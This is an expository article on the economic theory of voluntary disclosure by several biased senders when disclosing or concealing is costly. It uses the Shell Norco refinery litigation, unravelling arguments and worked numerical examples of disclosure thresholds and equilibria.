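# Voluntary disclosure by several biased senders when disclosing or concealing is costly

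## Who sends, who decides, and what a message costs

In economic theory, voluntary disclosure is the choice an interested party makes between showing evidence to a decision-maker and hiding it, when he cannot fake it. Parties to lawsuits often face this choice. On May 5, 1988, the catalytic cracking unit at Shell Oil's refinery in Norco, Louisiana, exploded, and a class action followed. Shell tested material from the unit, and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the results, which would have saved them the considerable expense of running the same tests.

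Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, American litigants can usually obtain from each other any relevant matter that is not privileged, in proportion to the needs of the case. The rule makes an exception for experts whom a party employs to prepare for trial but does not plan to call as witnesses. In *Adams v. Shell Oil Co*, Judge Mentz (1990) refused the plaintiffs any discovery of such experts. In a later order, he let the plaintiffs question ten members of Shell's investigation team, but only about what they had known before they took on that work. According to the earlier *Order and Reasons*, Shell had told the court that it had not yet decided which test results to use at trial. Shell therefore had some room to review its results and present those that helped its case.

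Now suppose that the plaintiffs do pay for their own tests, on other samples and in another laboratory, and that they too can choose which results to show. One side's readiness to show evidence could make the other side more or less willing to show its own. A party's silence may look worse when its opponent discloses, which is a reason to disclose. But a party may also expect the court to learn a good deal anyway, and save itself the trouble.

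People often defend adversarial procedure on the ground that rival parties bring out the facts. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who relies on his own investigation. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. Shin attributed the advantage to how an adversarial procedure can allocate the burden of proof. If one party's disclosures discourage the other's, however, a second party adds less information than it seems to.

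### The game

In the theory, the dispute has a single unknown, the state ω, which is 1 if Shell was at fault and 0 if not. Everyone starts from the same probability π that the state is 1, called the common prior. The plaintiffs and Shell are the senders, and the judge is the decision maker.

Sender *i* receives evidence with probability pᵢ < 1, independently of whether the other sender does. An informed sender sees a signal, such as a test result, rather than the state itself. From the signal he works out the probability that the state is 1, which is his private belief, s. Each signal leads to some private belief, so the signal can be labelled by that belief, and disclosing it is called "showing s". The two senders' signals are independent given the true state, as when two laboratories make unrelated errors.

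Play goes in this order. Chance fixes the state and hands out the evidence. Both senders then act at the same time, and an informed one chooses between showing s and staying silent. The judge sees the two messages, forms a belief β that the state is 1, and acts on it. A sender's payoff is

- b × β if he stays silent,
- b × β − c if he discloses.

The bias b is +1 for an upward-biased sender, who wants the judge's belief to be as high as possible (the plaintiffs), and −1 for a downward-biased sender, who wants it to be as low as possible (Shell). Everyone knows each sender's bias.

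The message cost c is the same for both senders and is measured in units of the judge's belief, so c = 0.05 means that disclosing costs a sender as much as losing five percentage points of that belief. If showing evidence costs x and hiding it costs y, then c = x − y, because only the difference can affect the sender's choice. Legal fees and exposed trade secrets raise c, while fines for suppressing evidence lower it, possibly below zero. A positive c is a disclosure cost and a negative c is a concealment cost.

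The payoff is also linear in β, which is restrictive. This assumption suits a judge who sets damages in proportion to the probability of fault. (Formally, she chooses a number between 0 and 1 to minimise its expected squared distance from ω, and her best choice is β.) It suits a criminal court rather badly, since a prosecutor there mostly cares whether the belief is high enough to convict.

A sender who received nothing can only stay silent, and he cannot prove that he has nothing to show. Producing a test report proves that it exists, but no document proves that there is no report, so a party who never ran a test looks exactly like one who ran a test and hid the result. Any message open to an uninformed sender is also open to an informed one. At Norco there was no doubt about whether the sender had evidence, because everyone knew that Shell had results. Such doubt matters a great deal because,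 without it and without costs, silence would reveal that the sender was hiding something. In the classic unravelling argument, as Gieczewski and Titova (2026) put it in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation".

Economists also study two related kinds of communication, which differ from verifiable disclosure in what constrains the sender. In verifiable disclosure, the sender learns his information and then decides what to reveal, but whatever he reveals must be true. In cheap talk, he can send the same messages whatever the truth is. In persuasion with commitment, he fixes a rule for what he will reveal before he learns anything. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) compares verifiable disclosure with persuasion with commitment. Its sender has more freedom than Shell does here, because he may make any true statement, however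 vague, while Shell must either hand over the report or say nothing.

### How beliefs move

The judge updates by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of state 1 are its probability divided by the probability of state 0, and

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence in state 1 divided by its probability in state 0.

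In an invented example, the prior probability that the company was at fault (state 1) is 0.6, so the prior odds are 3 to 2. A test comes out positive in three out of four cases where the company was at fault, and in one out of eight where it was not. A positive result is therefore six times as likely in state 1, and it raises the odds to 9 to 1 and the belief to 0.9. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.875, or 2/7, which lowers the odds to 3 to 7 and the belief to 0.3. A sender with this test therefore holds a private belief of either 0.9 or 0.3. The likelihood ratios of independent results multiply, so a second, independent positive raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 54 to 1, a belief of about 0.98. The judge can therefore deal with the senders' messages one at a time and in either order.

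A sender's silence is also evidence. Suppose, ignoring the plaintiffs for now, that Shell has a result with probability 0.8 and shows it only if it is negative. Shell is then silent with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3 in state 0. The likelihood ratio of silence is 8/3, which raises the odds of state 1 to 4 to 1 and the judge's belief to 0.8. Her belief after one sender's silence, before she takes account of anyone else, is called the nondisclosure belief. It is below 0.9, the belief she would hold after seeing a positive result, because Shell may have had no result to show.

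These movements cancel out on average. Before the test, a positive and a negative result are equally likely, and the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6, which equals the prior. This holds for any evidence, because a person who expected to become more confident would already have reason to be more confident. A sequence of beliefs in which the expected posterior always equals the prior is called a martingale. The same is true when a sender is selectively silent. In the example, the judge observes silence with probability 0.6 and raises his belief to 0.8, and observes a negative result with probability 0.4 and lowers it to 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Shell hides every bad result it gets, but gains nothing on average if the judge knows this. Before a sender learns his evidence, his strategy can change only how often he expects to incur the cost c.

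The analysis changes once a sender has learned his result. Suppose that Shell discloses a negative result. Shell and the judge then share a belief of 0.3, and both expect her final belief to average 0.3 whatever the plaintiffs show. With linear payoffs, the value of disclosing therefore does not depend on the other sender. Suppose instead that Shell conceals a positive result. Its private belief is 0.9, while the judge's is 0.8. The averaging rule applies only to a person's forecast of his own beliefs, so it does not give Shell's forecast of the judge's. Any effect of one sender on the other must come through this difference between Shell's belief and the judge's.

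The statistician David Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. For example, an upward-biased sender who shows every s above 0.5 is more informative than one who shows only s above 0.7, because replacing the first sender's messages between 0.5 and 0.7 with silence reproduces what the second would send. A sender who has evidence more often is also more informative than one who has it less often, because an observer could mimic the second by discarding some of the first's disclosures at random.

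Blackwell proved that one source is at least as good as another for every decision maker and every decision exactly when it is more informative, meaning that adding noise to it can reproduce the other. Because the ranking must hold for every decision, many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. A sender who shows only good news and one who shows only bad news are typically such a pair, since adding noise to either source cannot reproduce the other.

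### Equilibrium, substitutes and complements

What a sender shows depends on how the judge would interpret his silence, which in turn depends on what he would have shown. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other. Each sender makes his best choice given the other's strategy and how the judge interprets messages, and she interprets them by applying Bayes' rule to the strategies the senders actually use.

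In the Shell example, the judge reads silence as 0.8. If the result is negative, Shell gets −0.8 from silence and −0.3 − c from disclosure, so it discloses if c is no more than 0.5. If the result is positive, Shell gets −0.8 from silence and −0.9 − c from disclosure, so it hides the result unless c is below −0.1, meaning that hiding costs more than 0.1. Disclosing the negative result and hiding the positive one is therefore an equilibrium for any c between −0.1 and 0.5. Outside that range, Shell would want to act differently, and the judge's reading of silence would have to change too.

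When test results can take a range of values, each sender follows a cut-off rule. His disclosure threshold is the private belief at which he is indifferent between disclosing and concealing. The plaintiffs, who are biased upward, disclose when their belief is above their threshold, and Shell, which is biased downward, discloses when its belief is below its own. A lower threshold therefore means more disclosure by an upward-biased sender and less by a downward-biased one.

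The question about the two litigants is whether their disclosures are strategic substitutes or strategic complements, terms economists first used for rival firms choosing how much to produce. Disclosures are strategic substitutes if each sender discloses less when the other discloses more, and strategic complements if each discloses more when the other does. The terms describe how one sender responds to the other, not whether their evidence is interchangeable. The plaintiffs' test and Shell's test may both be well worth having even where disclosures are substitutes.

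If Shell and the plaintiffs have separate evidence and their payoffs are linear in the judge's belief, the effect of one side's disclosure on the other's depends on which action is costly. When disclosing is costly, disclosures are strategic substitutes, so Shell becomes less willing to show its results as the plaintiffs become more willing to show theirs. When concealing is costly, disclosures are strategic complements, so Shell becomes more willing as the plaintiffs do.

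## Unravelling: why free evidence comes out

Suppose the judge is certain that Shell has a test result, which Shell can show for free or hide without penalty. Shell cannot keep a positive result from her, because it would show a negative one and she therefore takes silence to mean the result is positive. Her belief rises to 0.9, just as it would if she had read the report.

The argument takes one step when there are two possible results, but the judge has to repeat it when there are more. Economists call the repeated version unravelling. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the word to a 1978 article by Viscusi, who used an example from the labour market.

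### Five levels of quality

Most of the early work concerns sellers and buyers. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller (the sender) knows the quality and can prove it at no cost with a certificate he cannot forge. The buyer (the decision maker) knows he has the certificate. She pays a price equal to the quality she expects, and he wants the highest price he can get.

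If sellers never disclosed, the buyer would learn nothing from silence and would pay 3, the average quality. A seller with quality 5 would then do better to show his certificate and collect 5. Once the buyer realises this, she takes silence to rule out quality 5 and pays only 2.5, the average of the other four levels. The seller with quality 4 then has a reason to disclose, and the same reasoning applies next to quality 3 and then to quality 2.

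| Qualities still silent | Price of silence | What the best of them gets by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the end, only the seller with quality 1 might still stay silent. He gets 1 whether or not he discloses, and the buyer knows the quality in every case.

These steps need not happen one after another, because buyer and seller can both work them out in advance. The result also follows more directly. If sellers of two or more qualities stayed silent in equilibrium, the buyer would pay silent sellers an average of those qualities, and the best of them would earn more by disclosing. So sellers of at most one quality stay silent, and that quality must be the lowest. If only sellers of quality 3 stayed silent, for example, the buyer would pay a silent seller 3, and sellers of quality 1 and 2 would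 stay silent too. This holds however likely each quality is. Even if only one product in a thousand had quality 5, its seller would earn more by disclosing than by accepting an average that included worse products.

The average price is still 3 by the averaging rule, so sellers as a group gain nothing from disclosing. They disclose anyway because each decides after learning his own quality.

### From takeover bids to salesmen

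Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied tender offers, in which a bidder tries to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders. Under the American Williams Act, as Cox and Hazen describe it in *Federal And State Takeover Laws*, a bidder must reveal who he is, why he is bidding and what he plans to do. Grossman and Hart analysed offers in which the bidder has to state his purpose, which raised the question of what he would reveal voluntarily.

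A year later, Grossman (1981) gave the general result for product quality in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He thought it fairly obvious that good sellers will set themselves apart from bad ones if new sellers can enter the market freely. He therefore considered the seller with the most to gain from misleading people, a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has no reputation to protect. This seller is not allowed to lie, but he can be as vague as he likes.

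In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that could hold between 0 and 100 apples. If he states that it holds at least six, the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. She can work this out without experience of this seller or similar ones, by asking which seller would find it profitable to say what he said.

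Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, formalized the argument as a game in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about his product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity he sells. Under a weaker notion of equilibrium, the buyer could ignore every report, and the salesman would therefore never say anything useful. Milgrom ruled this out by using sequential equilibrium, which requires the buyer to act in her own interest after any report, including one she did not expect. In every sequential equilibrium of his game, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to her purchase.

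The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full facts would. But by the averaging rule for beliefs, her estimate after his report and her estimate given the full facts must both average out to what she expected before she heard anything. If the first were too high for some facts, it would have to be too low for others, which it never is. So his report always leaves her with the same estimate as the full facts would.

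Milgrom used the term "extreme skepticism" for the buyer's assumption that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as his report allows. Economists now call such a reading of silence or vagueness a sceptical belief. Because of such beliefs, the model of the two litigants loses little by allowing them only to show or hide a report. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), who set out that model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, note that their results would still hold if a sender could make any true statement, because the decision maker would interpret a vague one in the way least favourable to the sender.

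### What the argument needs

The evidence has to be verifiable. If sellers could print their own certificates, they would all claim quality 5 and the buyer would go on paying 3. Grossman found a partial solution for products whose quality nobody can prove but whose failures anyone can see, such as cars. In his model, buyers who dislike risk can treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them, and sellers of every quality offer a full one.

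Disclosure also has to be free, or a seller whose quality is only slightly above the price a silent seller gets will stay silent. The buyer must also know that the seller is informed. Milgrom's buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", so she doesn't have to wonder, as the judge does, whether a silent sender is hiding anything. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, only that uncertainty prevents full disclosure when disclosing is free or concealing is costly.

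The sender's preferences must also be monotone, meaning that he always wants to move the belief in the same direction, and the decision maker must know which direction that is. Suppose a company can show its audited accounts to a town council. The company's profits are at one of five equally likely levels, 1 to 5. Half of these companies are about to bid for a contract and want to look profitable, while the other half are about to ask for a subsidy and want to look poor. The council cannot tell which kind of company this is.

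There is now an equilibrium in which the council takes silence to mean a profit of 3. Contract seekers disclose profits of 4 and 5 and hide 1 and 2. Subsidy seekers do the reverse. The silent companies' average profit is 3, so the council's inference is correct, but it never learns which of them are rich. More scepticism would not help, because if the council took silence to mean a profit of 1, every subsidy seeker with a higher profit would hide its accounts.

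Preferences can fail to be monotone in ordinary markets too. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, considered products with several attributes and customers with different tastes. Under some combinations of tastes, a firm may conceal its quality even though disclosure is free, whether that quality is high or low. Dranove and Jin explain that better-informed customers may respond more strongly to price, so firms compete harder on price. A firm may then prefer to leave customers unsure of its quality.

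The last condition is that the decision maker draws the sceptical inference. If a buyer never asks why a seller is silent and pays every silent seller the overall average of 3, sellers with quality 4 and 5 show their certificates, while those with quality 1 and 2 hide theirs and collect 3. Unravelling stops after this first step because the price paid to silent sellers never falls.

A limit on the buyer's attention does less damage. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts, say three out of ten. In the equilibrium he described, the salesman reports the three most favourable, and the buyer assumes the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. She isn't fooled, but she knows less than the salesman does.

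### Many players with private information

In these models one person has the evidence and another makes the decision. Often, though, several people hold private information and all of them act, as when rival firms each know their own costs and choose how much to produce. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, gave conditions under which players in such games disclose everything before they act. The main condition is again monotonicity. A low-cost firm will produce a lot, and a rival that knows this tends to cut back. Every firm therefore wants its costs to look as low as possible, and its rivals can take silence to mean the highest possible cost.

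Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, showed that full disclosure does not require everyone to want to look the same way. In their model, all players simultaneously disclose evidence in public, at no cost, and then choose their actions. A player's type is his private information, and one type wants to imitate another if he would do better when everyone mistook him for the other than when everyone knew the truth.

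A vague message could have come from any of several types. If this group has a member whom nobody else in it wants to imitate, the other players can attribute the message to him. Hagenbach and colleagues call him a worst-case type. Nobody in the group then gains by being vague, because a vague sender is taken for the worst-case type. With the five qualities, each seller wants to imitate all the better ones, so the worst-case type of any group is its lowest member. The buyer reasons the same way about "at least six" apples.

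The condition also covers cases where nobody wants to look as good as possible. Suppose a department needs one, two or three new posts, and its head can document the true number. The director grants as many posts as she believes the department needs. The head's ideal is 0.7 posts more than the true need, and he is worse off the further the grant is from that ideal. If the department needs one post, he would like the director to believe it needs two, since 2 is closer than 1 to his ideal of 1.7, but he would not like her to believe it needs three. If it needs two, he would like her to believe it needs three, and if it needs three, he is content with the truth. He never wants to pass off a larger need as a need for one post, so the director can read silence as a need for one, and the head then documents any larger need.

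Every finite group has a worst-case type exactly when the wishes to imitate never form a circle. If some types do form a circle, each is one that another wants to imitate, so that group has no worst-case type. Conversely, if a finite group has no worst-case type, we can start from any member, find another who wants to imitate him, then one who wants to imitate that member, and continue until a member repeats, which completes a circle. The companies facing the council form such a circle. A contract seeker with a profit of 2 would like to pass for a company with a profit of 4, and a subsidy seeker with a profit of 4 would like to pass for one with a profit of 2.

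Without circles, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists exactly when each type can send some message for which he is himself a worst-case type. Anyone who can prove his type precisely has such a message. This result, from Hagenbach and colleagues, is weaker than Milgrom's because there may be other equilibria in which players hide things, whereas Milgrom's salesman discloses everything in every sequential equilibrium.

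Many games of practical interest have no circles of imitation. Suppose types can be ranked from low to high and, whenever a low type gains by looking higher, a higher type would gain by it too. If a low type wants to pass for a high one, the high type then prefers to be known as high, so the two cannot both want to change places. Hagenbach and colleagues used a condition of this kind to study voters who debate a proposal before voting on it. If higher types never make the proposal less attractive to anyone, and the voters' types are independent, there is an equilibrium in which the voters share all their evidence under majority rule and other voting rules short of unanimity. The unanimity case is simpler still, because the voters' wishes to imitate are then monotone.

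### Disclosure laws and the puzzle of silence

Grossman distinguished laws against lying, which his argument needs, from laws that compel sellers to reveal particular facts. He concluded that compelling disclosure adds nothing when lying is illegal and disclosure is free, because sellers will reveal the facts anyway.

Grossman also thought that broad disclosure laws could do harm. American securities law requires a company that issues shares to disclose every fact material to a buyer. If the shares later do badly, buyers can sue and search the company's records for something it left out. The company protects itself by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and buyers have to pay to make sense of it. The disclosures may then be too noisy to reveal quality. He did see a purpose for such laws where buyers do not know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. He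 also told readers to treat his conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly.

Requiring disclosure can also change how much there is to disclose. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all the findings.

But if the unravelling argument described real markets well, few people would have asked for such laws. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists cases in which sellers withheld evidence that was verifiable and apparently cheap to show. Many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until the authorities made them, and many grocery store foods carried no nutritional information until it became compulsory. Many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. It is hard to believe that all the restaurants that posted nothing had the worst grade,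 or that their customers thought so.

At least one of the conditions must therefore fail in these markets, and a legislator would want to know which. Dranove and Jin cite Jovanovic's 1982 result that when sellers are silent only because disclosure is costly, requiring disclosure by law produces more of it than is worth the cost. They also report that when customers are too trusting, such a law can leave customers better off, often at the expense of firms' profits. A legislator can't tell which case applies just from seeing that a restaurant has posted no grade.

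## One sender: how costs and doubt create silence

A restaurant with a respectable grade may post nothing because posting costs too much. It may also stay silent because customers don't know whether an inspector ever came, so they allow that a restaurant with no posted grade may not have been inspected. Economists modelled both explanations in the 1980s. Everyone in these models draws the sceptical inference correctly, but some evidence still stays hidden.

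An invented example, with figures calculated from the model and not taken from any published paper, fits both. An upward-biased plaintiff is the only sender, and the prior is 1/2. If he has a test result, his private belief s is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. (This is the case when s has density 2s if the company was at fault and 2(1 − s) if it was not.)

### Paying to disclose

Suppose first that the judge is certain the plaintiff has a result, so p = 1, and that showing it costs him 0.1. If plaintiffs never disclosed, silence would leave the judge's belief at 0.5, and any plaintiff with a private belief above 0.6 would gain by showing his result. Once the judge expects those plaintiffs to disclose, she infers from silence that the plaintiff's private belief is between 0 and 0.6, so her belief after silence drops to 0.3. Plaintiffs with private beliefs above 0.4 then disclose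 too. Her belief after silence falls to 0.2, which lowers the cut-off to 0.3, and repeating the same reasoning lowers it to 0.25 and then 0.225.

The steps keep shrinking and never take the cut-off below 0.2. When the cut-off is 0.2, the judge's belief after silence is 0.1, the average of the private beliefs below 0.2. A plaintiff whose private belief is 0.2 therefore gets 0.1 from staying silent and also 0.1 from disclosing, after the cost. Without the cost, each step would halve the cut-off, and it would keep falling toward 0.

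The cut-off here is twice the cost, so plaintiffs with results below 0.2 stay silent. If the judge always took silence for the worst possible result, only those below 0.1 would. But the judge bases the estimate on the average result among silent plaintiffs, which is higher than the worst, so plaintiffs between 0.1 and 0.2 stay silent as well.

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied costly disclosure by businesses that know the quality of what they sell. Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) did the same for a manager who has a signal about his firm's value and cares about its market price. Verrecchia's cost is usually interpreted as the harm to the firm when competitors or regulators use what it publishes against it. In slides on his paper, Zhu notes that such a cost may fall over time, lowering the threshold, and connects this with delays in reporting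 accounting numbers. If the cost in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and a sender at 0.15 would stay silent at first and disclose later.

Jovanovic concluded that businesses disclose more than is socially optimal, and the example shows one reason why. By the averaging rule, plaintiffs as a group gain nothing from disclosing, yet four in five of them pay 0.1 to avoid being taken for someone worse, an average cost of 0.08 per plaintiff. His conclusion held whether or not the information had more than private value, and he proposed that governments subsidise sales without disclosure. He cautioned that these results seem to depend on special features such as the impossibility of misrepresentation.

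A positive disclosure cost does not guarantee that any firm stays silent, though accounting researchers often write as if it did. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) compares the value of a firm at the disclosure threshold with the average value of all the firms below it. Some firms can stay silent in equilibrium only if the gap between these values equals the cost at some threshold. In the uniform example the gap is half the threshold, so for any small cost there is a threshold where the gap equals the cost. If firms' values follow a Laplace distribution, which has a long lower tail, the gap never falls below 1. With a cost under 1, a firm at any threshold then gains by disclosing, because silence would group it with firms of much lower value. A judge's belief cannot go below 0, so there is no such tail among her plaintiffs, and some of them do stay silent.

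Bertomeu and colleagues have an odder counterexample, which does apply to her. Suppose a plaintiff can publicly waste any sum he likes. He wastes an amount equal to his private belief, say 0.04, and the judge infers his belief from that amount. Plaintiffs with beliefs above 0.1 pay for a proper report instead. Nobody gains by behaving differently, and the judge learns everything. But no plaintiff is better off than in the ordinary equilibrium, and those below 0.2 are worse off, so it is hard to see why plaintiffs would settle on this one. Bertomeu and colleagues have the same doubt.

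### Hiding among the uninformed

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye offered two theories of why managers might withhold nonproprietary information. He called information nonproprietary if disclosing it could not change the firm's future earnings (before senior managers' pay). Later models took up one of the theories, that managers might withhold information because investors are unsure whether the manager has any. Jung and Kwon (1988) modeled this situation in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, with managers who know nothing, managers who withhold and managers who disclose.

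To see how this works, set the cost to zero and let the plaintiff have a result with probability p. He shows it if his private belief is above a threshold t. The judge then hears nothing in two cases. With probability 1 − p he has no result, and her belief should stay at the prior π. With probability p × F(t) he has one and hides it, where F(t) is the chance that an informed plaintiff's private belief is below t. Her belief should then be m(t), the mean of the private beliefs he conceals. Since she can't tell the cases apart, her nondisclosure belief is the average of π and m(t), weighted by how likely each case is:

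N(t) = [(1 − p) × π + p × F(t) × m(t)] / [(1 − p) + p × F(t)].

In the example F(t) is t and m(t) is t/2. With p = 1/2, the formula becomes

N(t) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t)).

| Threshold t | Nondisclosure belief N(t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.433 |
| 0.414 | 0.414 |
| 0.6 | 0.425 |
| 0.8 | 0.456 |
| 1 | 0.500 |

The judge's belief after silence is 1/2 when t = 0 and when t = 1. If t = 0, only uninformed plaintiffs are silent, and if t = 1, all plaintiffs are, so the judge learns nothing from silence in either case.

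In between, when the threshold t rises slightly, plaintiffs whose private belief is just at t join the silent group. They lower the group's average, N(t), if t is below N(t) and raise it if t is above N(t). N(t) is therefore lowest where it equals t.

That lowest point is also the equilibrium when disclosure is free. A plaintiff discloses if s is higher than what the judge will believe after silence, so the threshold must satisfy N(t) = t. In the example, the solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The equilibrium threshold makes the judge more sceptical of silence than any other threshold she might attribute to the plaintiff, a result economists call the minimum principle.

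She is still not sceptical enough to make plaintiffs disclose every result, and they hide about 41 per cent of them. If she saw the hidden results, her belief about these plaintiffs would average 0.207, but because they stay silent it is 0.414. The plaintiffs who never had a result bear all of the corresponding loss, because her belief about them is also 0.414 when it should be 0.5.

Bertomeu and colleagues give a short proof that the equilibrium is unique when doubt is the only friction. Suppose there were two equilibria, and silence led to a higher belief in one of them. An informed plaintiff gets the higher of s and the belief after silence, and an uninformed one gets the belief after silence. The judge's belief, averaged over all plaintiffs, would then also be higher in that equilibrium, which is impossible because by the averaging rule it must equal the prior in both.

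This kind of hiding is hard to detect, but Jung and Kwon suggested one sign of it. Sometimes investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared. Those managers probably already had the information and withheld it.

### Cost and doubt together

Now add a message cost c, positive or negative, to the judge's doubt. Disclosure gives the plaintiff s − c and silence gives him N(t). At the threshold s equals t and he is indifferent, so

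N(t) = t − c.

Setting c = 0 gives Dye's case, and setting p = 1 gives Verrecchia's. (Bertomeu and colleagues arrive at the same condition by adding a fixed cost to Jung and Kwon's equation.) In the example with p = 1/2 the solution is

t = c − 1 + √(2 + c²),

as long as c is between −0.5 and 0.5. At a cost of 0.5 or more even a plaintiff with s = 1 stays silent, since silence alone leaves the judge at 1/2. If hiding costs 0.5 or more, everyone with a result shows it.

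| Chance of having a result | Hiding costs 0.1 | No cost | Disclosing costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.414 | 0.518 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.218 | 0.309 | 0.418 |
| p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The thresholds rise from left to right because a higher net cost makes disclosure less attractive. They fall from top to bottom because a judge who thinks the plaintiff is more likely to have a result is more suspicious when he shows nothing, so the plaintiff gains less by staying silent.

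The effects of the two frictions are not additive. A disclosure cost of 0.1 raises the threshold by 0.2 when p = 1, but only by about 0.1 when p = 1/2. At p = 1, every sender who falls silent raises the value of silence for the rest. This feedback is weaker with doubt because the nondisclosure belief starts at its minimum, where a small rise in the threshold hardly changes it.

The stakes also matter. If the plaintiff cares twice as much about the judge's belief, he acts as if the cost were half as large. Kartik and colleagues observe that a sender with a stronger motive to persuade therefore discloses more when disclosing is costly but less when concealing is. In the example with p = 1/2, doubling the stakes lowers the threshold from 0.518 to 0.465 when disclosing is costly and raises it from 0.318 to 0.365 when concealing is.

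### One equilibrium or several

With a concealment cost or no cost at all, the equilibrium is unique for any distribution of private beliefs. In these cases, the condition N(t) = t − c implies that N(t) is at least t. In that range, N(t) falls as the threshold t rises, while t − c increases, so the two can be equal at only one threshold.

With a disclosure cost, N(t) must be below t, where it rises with the threshold. Both sides of the equation then rise, so they can meet more than once if N(t) is steeper than the line over some range. The uniform example has only one equilibrium, partly because the distribution is even.

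*Random Disclosure Costs* gives an example in which firm values fall into two clusters, with a third of firms around 2.7 and the rest around 7.4. Every firm knows its value and pays 3 to disclose it. If investors expect only the poorer cluster to stay silent, they value a silent firm at about 2.9. A firm worth 7.4 then discloses, because it keeps 4.4 after the cost. If investors expect most of the richer cluster to stay silent too, they value a silent firm at about 5.8, and the same firm does better by staying silent. Each expectation is self-fulfilling, so both outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, investors value a silent firm at about 3.7.

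These equilibria exist because disclosure uses up resources. Senders' average payoff is the average value minus what they spend on disclosing, so an equilibrium with less disclosure can leave none of them worse off. The uniqueness proof for doubt alone fails at this step when disclosure is costly.

The equilibrium with the lowest threshold is the most informative and the best for a decision maker. Before he learns his evidence, a sender prefers the one with the highest threshold, because the decision maker's belief is the same on average and the sender incurs the disclosure cost less often. Bertomeu and colleagues also argue for the highest threshold. They reason that silent firms could propose the more generous reading of silence to investors, and that exactly the firms for which this reading is correct would gain from proposing it. Investors might not accept the proposal, however.

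The choice of equilibrium affects what a change in cost does. In the highest and lowest equilibria, a higher cost means less disclosure, as in the table. In the middle one it means more. Kartik and colleagues therefore state their results for the highest and lowest, where a single sender who has evidence more often, or who can disclose it more cheaply, never leaves the decision maker worse off. (A second sender can upset both conclusions when disclosing is costly.)

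### Costs that only the sender knows

In all these models, nobody discloses news below a sharp cut-off. They therefore cannot explain why managers often issue forecasts that are worse than analysts expected.

Bertomeu and colleagues respond by letting the cost vary from firm to firm and assuming that investors cannot see it. A firm discloses if its value minus its own cost exceeds the value investors place on a silent firm. A firm with mediocre news and a low cost may therefore disclose, while a firm with better news and a high cost stays silent. Doubt about whether the sender has evidence is the special case in which the cost is zero for some senders and infinite for the others. The plaintiff with p = 1/2 and c = 0.1 is here a sender whose cost is 0.1 or infinite with equal probability.

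They estimated this model on 19,060 firm-years of data about managers' earnings forecasts, measuring everything in standard deviations of earnings per share. The average cost was about 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 4. They assumed that costs are normally distributed, which puts about a third of the distribution below zero. Taken literally, this means that hiding was the costly choice for about a third of the observations. The estimate depends heavily on the normal distribution and on the assumption that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. If the two are correlated, the data are consistent with a range of answers. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that the cost has the same sign for every firm.

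### When the reader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge understands a report exactly as the plaintiff does. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, drop this assumption and find that every firm may disclose even though disclosure is costly.

In their model, a firm's value comes from a normal distribution. The firm knows its value, and investors know that it does. If the firm pays c to disclose, investors see its value plus a random error that the firm cannot predict. They also know that only firms above some threshold disclose. Investors cannot tell a firm right at the threshold from the better firms that also disclosed, so on average they overrate it. Disclosure is therefore worth more to this firm than it would be if investors saw its value without error.

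As an extreme case of the uniform example, suppose the judge garbles reports so badly that she learns only whether the plaintiff disclosed. Let p = 1 and c = 0.1 again. If plaintiffs above t disclose, her belief is (1 + t)/2 when they do and t/2 when they don't. The difference is 1/2 at every threshold, far more than the cost, so every plaintiff discloses, including the one whose private belief is 0. When the judge read reports accurately, a fifth of them stayed silent. But now she learns nothing, because everybody discloses and she can't read the reports. With milder noise she would learn something, but not everything the plaintiffs know, even if they all disclosed.

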